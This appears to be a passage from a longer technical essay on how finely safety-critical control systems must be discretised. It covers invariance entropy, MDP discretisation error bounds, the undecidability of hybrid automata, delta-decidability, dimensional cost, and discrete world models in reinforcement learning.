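### Invariance entropy

Safety usually requires the state to remain in a safe set Q, and this can need a different amount of information. Colonius and Kawan (2008), in *Invariance Entropy for Control Systems*, measure it by counting control plans, which are schedules of commands fixed in advance. Let r(T) be the smallest number of plans such that every starting state in Q has at least one plan that keeps the system in Q until time T. The invariance entropy is the long-run growth rate of this number,

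h = lim (1/T) log₂ r(T) as T → ∞

where T is in steps or seconds and h is in bits per step or per second. A plan can't react to anything, so the number of plans shows how many situations the controller has to tell apart.

Tomar, Kawan and Zamani (2020), in *Numerical over-approximation of invariance entropy via finite abstractions*, use an example that is small enough to work out by hand. The state consists of two numbers, x between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. At each step, the controller chooses a command u between −1 and 1, and the state becomes

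x → 2x + u and y → y/2 + u

Two cells are enough here. The controller sends u = 1 if x is negative and u = −1 otherwise, which keeps both numbers in range forever. It needs at least one bit per step. Under any fixed plan, the gap between two values of x doubles at each step, so a plan that works for n steps covers a range of starting values at most 2/2ⁿ wide. Covering the full range from −1 to 1 therefore takes at least 2ⁿ plans, and the entropy is exactly one bit per step.

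This minimum tolerates no measurement error. If the sensor reads x = 0.01 as negative, the controller sends u = 1 and x becomes 1.02, which is outside the safe set. A third cell fixes this. If the controller sends u = 1 for readings below −0.25, u = −1 for readings above 0.25, and u = 0 in between, the system stays safe even when every reading of x is wrong by up to 0.25.

For linear systems in continuous time with a limited range of commands, Colonius and Kawan show that the entropy is the sum of the positive growth rates. For example, when a weight is balanced upright on a light one-metre rod, small deviations grow roughly like e^(3.13t), with t in seconds, so balancing it requires 3.13/ln 2, or about 4.5, bits per second. A 12-bit sensor that takes ten readings a second supplies 120 bits per second, so by this standard Garcia's digital agent has far more information than it needs.

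A longer sampling interval can also increase the number of cells needed. With a reading every 0.2 seconds, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.87 between readings, so two cells are enough. With a reading every 0.5 seconds, it grows by a factor of 4.8, so the controller needs five.

The cart needs even less information. A single plan, braking fully, keeps it in the safe set x + v²/2 ≤ 10 from every state in that set, so the invariance entropy is 0. But a cart that always brakes is useless, and coasting for as long as is safe requires accurate readings of position and speed. Invariance entropy doesn't reflect the bits needed for a few such readings, because a fixed number of bits averages to zero over unlimited time.

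An unstable system also doesn't always need information to stay within bounds. The doubling map doubles small differences at every step, yet its state x stays between 0 and 1 without any control. For hyperbolic sets, Kawan (2020) shows in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* that the information rate needed to keep a system in the set is at least its total instability minus the instability that doesn't lead to exit. When the two are equal, an attractor inside the set already keeps the system there, so the controller needs no information.

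These are minimum requirements for a controller, which may use cleverly placed cells. Proving that the controller works takes more. In the two-cell example, the proof is a short calculation showing that 2x + u stays in range, and it treats x as a real number. A conservative abstraction with only those two cells would also succeed, but someone must know where to put the boundary.

### When no finite resolution is enough

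Suppose a motor must exactly cancel a constant load, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Each load requires a different command, so no finite set of commands works for all of them. If the motor may be off by 0.01, 50 commands are enough, however long the motor runs. Whether a finite discretisation exists therefore depends on whether the requirement allows any error.

Colonius and Kawan define two versions of entropy. The strict version requires the state to stay in Q, and it can be infinite. The ordinary version lets the state stray up to a small distance ε from Q, and ε shrinks to 0 only after the long-run rate is taken. They prove that this version is always finite. For discrete-time systems, Tomar and colleagues note that the strict version is finite exactly when one can divide Q into finitely many cells and give each cell a plan that keeps all its states in Q.

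The strict and ordinary entropies can differ even when the strict one is finite. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (Yao, 2026, preprint) gives an example in which the state includes a constant c that encodes an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. To stay exactly in the safe set, the control has to follow the sequence, one sign per unit of time. There are 2ᵀ possible sequences for T units of time, so the strict entropy is one bit per unit of time. But the effect of a wrong sign fades like e^(−t). With a tolerance of 0.01, the control only has to follow the first five signs, so 32 plans suffice forever and the ordinary entropy is 0.

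In the same example, approximating the continuous set of starting states with finitely many points gives the wrong strict entropy, however closely the points fill the set. The full set has a strict entropy of one bit per unit of time. For any finite set of starting states, the strict entropy is 0 because a finite number of plans is enough for all time, so refining the grid doesn't bring the answer closer.

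Yao's safe set allows only one value of the third state variable for each combination of the other two. Most engineering requirements, such as "stay at least a metre from the wall", allow a range of values, so a designer can aim for a slightly smaller set and use the difference as a tolerance. But a requirement such as "the agent has no incentive at all to resist shutdown" may be more like Yao's, and it would need a stated tolerance before any grid could represent it.

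### Estimating the rate

Tomar and colleagues presented the first numerical methods for computing guaranteed upper bounds on invariance entropy. Their method for systems without disturbances goes as follows:

1. Divide Q into many small boxes and use existing software to find, for each box, the commands that keep the system in Q.
2. Build a decision tree that assigns one command to each box and merges boxes with the same command into larger cells.
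3. Count how many different sequences of these larger cells the controlled system might pass through. The growth rate of this number is an upper bound on the entropy.

In tests, the bounds were of the same order of magnitude as the theoretical values, but the gap between them could not be quantified in general. The first step also still requires a fine grid.

For systems with disturbances, *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) shows that a related entropy is a tight lower bound on the data rate of any controller that keeps the system in Q. An earlier method for computing an upper bound on this entropy needed a graph with about 2^(2ⁿ) nodes for an abstraction with n states, or over four billion for five states. Tomar and colleagues found a method whose graph has at most n nodes.

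### Error bounds for discretised MDPs

A grid that is good enough for steering may be too coarse to predict how well the agent will do. For MDPs, one can calculate how much a grid distorts the prediction. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the discrete model treats every state like the centre of its cell, which is at most a distance h away. Let L_R limit how fast the reward changes with distance, and let L_P limit how fast the distribution of the next state changes, measured in total variation. The optimal value in the discrete model then differs from the true optimal value by at most

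h × [L_R/(1 − γ) + γL_P/(1 − γ)²]

In a single step, using the centre in place of the true state changes the reward by at most L_R h and the probabilities of the next state by at most L_P h. Since future values can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), the error in the probabilities changes the estimated value by at most γL_P h/(1 − γ). Both errors can recur at every later step, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) times their sum. An agent that follows the discrete model's best policy in the real system loses at most twice this bound.

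The required cell size depends strongly on the discount factor. If L_R and L_P are both 1 per metre, the bound is 100h for γ = 0.9 and 10,000h for γ = 0.99. Keeping the error bound within 1% of the maximum value requires an h of at most 1 mm in the first case and 0.1 mm in the second, so an agent that looks ten times further ahead needs cells ten times smaller in every dimension.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, showed that such costs are not just a weakness of simple grids. With n state variables, m action variables and a permitted error of ε, the worst case takes a number of operations of the order of

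[1/((1 − γ)²ε)]^(2n + m)

whatever algorithm one uses. Saldi, Linder and Yüksel (2017), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces*, proved that under fairly general conditions, policies from finite models come as close to optimal as one likes. For bounded spaces with smooth enough motion and rewards, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of discrete states and n is again the number of state variables. Halving the error then takes four times as many states with two variables, and 4,096 times as many with twelve.

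The bound above does not apply to the cart, because its motion is deterministic and total variation again gives no finite L_P. The earth mover's distance can be used instead, but a standard condition then requires that γ times the factor by which small differences can grow per step be less than 1. If distance is the larger of the differences in position and speed, a second of braking can double it, and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is too high. Giving speed more weight satisfies this condition. If a speed difference of 1 m/s counts as much as a position difference of 20 m, the sum of the two grows by at most 5% per step, which gives 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945.

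The wall is harder to deal with. If touching it ends all rewards, the reward jumps there, and no finite L_R exists either. Random disturbances would smooth out the jump, because the probability of touching the wall would rise gradually as the cart approached it.

### Reward is not safety

Even where these bounds hold, they limit the loss of expected reward, but not necessarily unsafe behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.9. An agent that never crashes has a value of 10, and one that is certain to crash after 44 steps has a value of about 9.90. A guarantee that the agent loses at most 0.1 compared with the optimal policy therefore allows a policy that is certain to crash, as long as the crash happens late enough.

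For safety, the bound has to apply to the unsafe event itself. Lavaei and colleagues distinguish four ways of measuring how close a finite model is to a random continuous system:

- the difference between the probabilities that each meets a given specification,
- the probability that their outputs stay within a given distance of each other,
- the expected size of the difference between their outputs,
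- an upper or lower bound on the real system's probability of meeting the specification, as an interval MDP provides.

The first and last are tied to a particular specification, such as "avoid the wall for a minute", so they can be less conservative. The other two cover a whole class of specifications but take more computation.

If a system has L_P as above and runs for N steps, replacing states with the centres of their cells changes the probability of collision by at most N × L_P × h. Suppose that only the cart's position matters and that random disturbances with a standard deviation of 10 cm affect it every second. L_P is then about 4 per metre. To get the probability of a collision within a minute right to one percentage point, h must be about 0.04 mm, which means around 120,000 cells on a ten-metre track. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every rounding error pushes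 the probability in the same direction, but anyone who wants to use fewer cells has to prove that the errors partly cancel.

### Whether an algorithm can find the resolution

An engineer could build a conservative abstraction, check it, and halve the cells until the check succeeds, instead of relying on a formula. But this procedure may never stop, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether it will.

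Algorithms can't decide every question about hybrid automata, which are machines with finitely many modes and real-valued variables that change continuously within each mode. *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes the decidable cases from the undecidable ones. In a rectangular automaton, each variable's rate of change lies between fixed limits in every mode, and the conditions for switching modes compare variables only with constants. An algorithm can always decide whether such an automaton can reach a given mode if each variable is reset whenever a switch changes the limits on its rate.

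Without such resets, the problem becomes undecidable as soon as an automaton with ordinary clocks gains a single variable that can run at two different rates, such as a stopwatch that can pause and resume. Such an automaton can store a whole number n as a clock reading such as 1/2ⁿ, and add 1 to n by halving the reading. With a few of these counters it can run any computer program, so deciding whether it reaches a given mode would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

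Therefore, no algorithm can compute an adequate resolution for every hybrid automaton. If one could, we could decide reachability for any hybrid automaton by building the finite model at that resolution and searching it, but reachability is undecidable in general.

### Tolerating small disturbances

A clock that stores large numbers as 1/2ⁿ needs unlimited precision, and any noise would destroy the information. Fränzle (1999) used this in *Analysis of Hybrid Systems: An Ounce of Realism Can Save an Infinity of States* to recover much of what undecidability had ruled out. For hybrid systems with polynomial laws, he gave a procedure for proving safety that can fail only if the system's safety depends on there being no noise at all. Roughly, if disturbances can always move the state by some small distance, then each round of the search either finds nothing new or adds a region of at least a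 certain size. A bounded state space has room for only finitely many such regions, so the search ends.

*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) presents a more general approach. Its algorithm takes a formula about bounded real variables, such as "the cart reaches 10 m", and a tolerance δ > 0. It returns either that the formula is false or that a version of it loosened by δ is true. The formulas may contain functions such as sines and exponentials, and even solutions of differential equations, which exact methods cannot handle in general.

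Suppose δ loosens the claim about the cart to "the cart reaches 9.99 m". For a cart that stops at 9.98 m, the algorithm must answer that the original claim is false, which proves the cart safe. For a cart that reaches 10 m, it must answer that the loosened claim is true. For a cart that stops at 9.995 m, it may give either answer, because both are correct.

Loosening the claim means giving up a verdict in borderline cases. If the loosened claim is true, the cart is within a centimetre of danger but may still be safe. This seems a good trade-off for engineering, since nobody should rely on a cart that is safe only by a few millimetres. The formula must also describe a bounded period with a bounded number of mode switches, so an answer about the next minute doesn't settle what happens later.

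Robustness guarantees that a fine enough resolution exists, but how fine it must be depends on how robust the system is. From the state (6.5 m, 2.5 m/s), the cart stops 0.375 m short of the wall. A cell of width h in both position and speed may also contain a state that is h further along and h faster, which moves the stopping point about 3.5h closer to the wall. The cells must therefore be no larger than about 10 cm by 10 cm/s, and smaller if later steps add error. If the cart stopped only 1 cm short from the same speed, the cells would have to be smaller than 3 mm by 3 mm/s. A plain grid covering ten metres and speeds up to 4 m/s needs about five million of these smaller cells, compared with 4,000 of the larger ones.

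### The growth of cost with dimension

A computer can easily handle five million cells, but the cart has only two state variables. Peper and colleagues illustrate the method on a unicycle with three variables, using ten cells per dimension, which gives 1,000 cells. With 100 cells per dimension, the number of cells grows with the number of variables as follows.

| State variables | Cells | Memory at one byte per cell | Time at a billion cells per second |
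|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1 terabyte | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | a trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

Even a rigid drone needs twelve variables: three for its position, three for its orientation and six for how fast these change. The table also understates the storage needed, because a real abstraction has to store several transitions for each action in each cell.

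Even the ACAS X grid, with its nearly 649 billion points in seven dimensions, averages only about 49 values per dimension.

Adaptive grids save cells by using small ones only where they matter. On a 100 by 100 grid for the cart, the boundary between safe and unsafe states passes through only about 180 of the 10,000 cells, and most of the others could be merged into larger ones. The boundary of a region with n dimensions generally has n − 1 dimensions, so an adaptive grid saves roughly one dimension. With twelve variables, the boundary alone would still need around 10²² small cells. Choosing the cells also takes time. On Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues' refinement did much worse than a plain grid.

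A designer can also remove variables before drawing a grid. Samari and colleagues describe reduced-order models, which have fewer variables than the original system and come with a bound on the difference between the two. Reducing twelve variables to three would cut the grid from 10²⁴ cells to a million. The reduced model still has continuous states, so it also needs a grid, and the error from the grid adds to the error from the reduction. For systems with random disturbances, the reduced model stays close to the original only with a certain probability.

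Compositional methods divide the system into parts and model each part separately. Six carts have twelve state variables in total, but six separate models with 10⁴ cells each have only 60,000 cells. This works if the carts don't affect one another much. Suppose each cart follows the one in front, with a position error of at most 1 cm plus k times the error of the cart it follows. If k is 0.5, no error ever exceeds 2 cm, however long the line of carts. If k is 1.1, the bound is about 8 cm for the sixth cart and almost 12 m for the fiftieth, which is too loose to be useful even though each separate model is still correct.

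Sampling can avoid the growth with dimension, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If 459 randomly chosen test runs are all safe, one can be 99% confident that at least 99% of such runs are safe, regardless of the number of variables. Up to 1% could still be unsafe, and the guarantee applies only to runs chosen in the same way as the tests. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million is unsafe would require 4.6 million safe runs.

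Samari and colleagues distinguish such statistical guarantees from two other types that engineers can get from data. The first type relies on a Lipschitz constant and covers every state, but it needs closely spaced samples throughout the state space, so the number of samples grows with dimension just as the number of cells does. The second type uses the structure of the system. For example, a braking cart that starts further along or moves faster always ends up further along, so engineers can check a whole box of starting states by testing only the corner with the greatest position and speed.

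In work from 2026, guarantees weaken as the number of variables rises. Peper and colleagues' strict proofs did not cover most of the good cells of the unicycle, which has only three variables. The neural-network methods that handle 13 and up to 80 variables provide no proof of safety.

### Discrete states that an agent learns

A learning system can develop its own discrete states, so nobody has to lay out a grid by hand. Some AI agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and plan or practise inside it. The network's internal state can consist of continuous numbers or symbols from a finite list.

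*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) compared discrete and continuous versions of an agent called DreamerV2 on 55 Atari video games. The random part of the agent's internal state was a list of 32 symbols, each with 32 possible values, in the discrete version and a list of numbers drawn from Gaussian distributions in the continuous one. The discrete version did better in 42 games, worse in 8 and about the same in 5.

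This is good evidence that discreteness can help an agent learn, but the states have little in common with cells on a grid. The 32 symbols allow 32³², or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations, far too many to check one by one. In both versions, the agent's internal state also had a continuous part, so even the discrete version was not a finite model in any useful sense.

Atari games are a favourable case for discrete states because they have discrete controls and run on digital hardware. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) tested discrete internal states on simulated robots with continuous states and actions, and found that they had advantages over continuous ones there too. The best results came from codes that preserve order, so that neighbouring values have similar codes. The usual alternative gives each symbol its own slot, which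 makes every pair of symbols equally different. For a cart's position, that would discard the fact that 6 m is closer to 7 m than to 1 m. The resulting agent performed competitively with leading agents that use discrete or continuous internal states.

The reason for the advantage is still unclear. Meyer, White and Machado (2024), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found that discrete representations let a world model of limited size predict more of its world accurately. They attributed the benefit to the information the representations contained, and possibly to how it was encoded, rather than to discreteness alone. These experiments concern Garcia's first question, about the agent's own representation. The simulated robots move according to the same equations whichever representation the agent uses.

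### Shorter time steps

An agent that uses Q-learning, a common type of learning, can do worse when it acts more often. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, then picks the action with the highest value. The shorter the time step, the less a single action matters. If braking for a full second is worth 1 more than coasting, then braking for a hundredth of a second is worth only about 0.01 more. An error of 0.05 in the estimates would not affect the first choice but could easily reverse the second.

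*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proved that Q(s, a) stops depending on the action as the time step approaches 0. In its experiments on simulated control tasks, standard deep Q-learning methods performed worse or failed as the steps got shorter. The paper proposed instead learning each action's advantage per unit of time, which doesn't vanish, and this version worked much better with short steps.

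Shorter steps also use more data per run. Suppose an engineer can collect 100,000 readings and wants to know how well a policy does over ten seconds. A reading every millisecond allows 10 runs, and a reading every tenth of a second allows 1,000. The shorter step measures each run more precisely, but the longer step shows more about how runs vary. *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation* (Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues, 2023) analysed this trade-off for linear systems and showed that the best time step depends on the amount of data. Its simulations of nonlinear control tasks showed the same pattern.

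A shorter time step can make the predictions worse if the cells stay the same size. The cart that coasts at 0.5 m/s always crosses its 1 m cell in two seconds, but it leaves with probability ½ at each step in the MDP with one-second steps. The predicted crossing time is then two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the probability of leaving is 5% per step. The average is still two seconds, but the standard deviation rises to about 1.9 seconds.

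The experiments with learned states and shorter time steps measure an agent's reward or the accuracy of reward estimates, not how often the agent leaves a safe set. An agent with a better score may well crash less if crashing reduces its reward enough, but the agent that is certain to crash after 44 steps would also have an excellent score.
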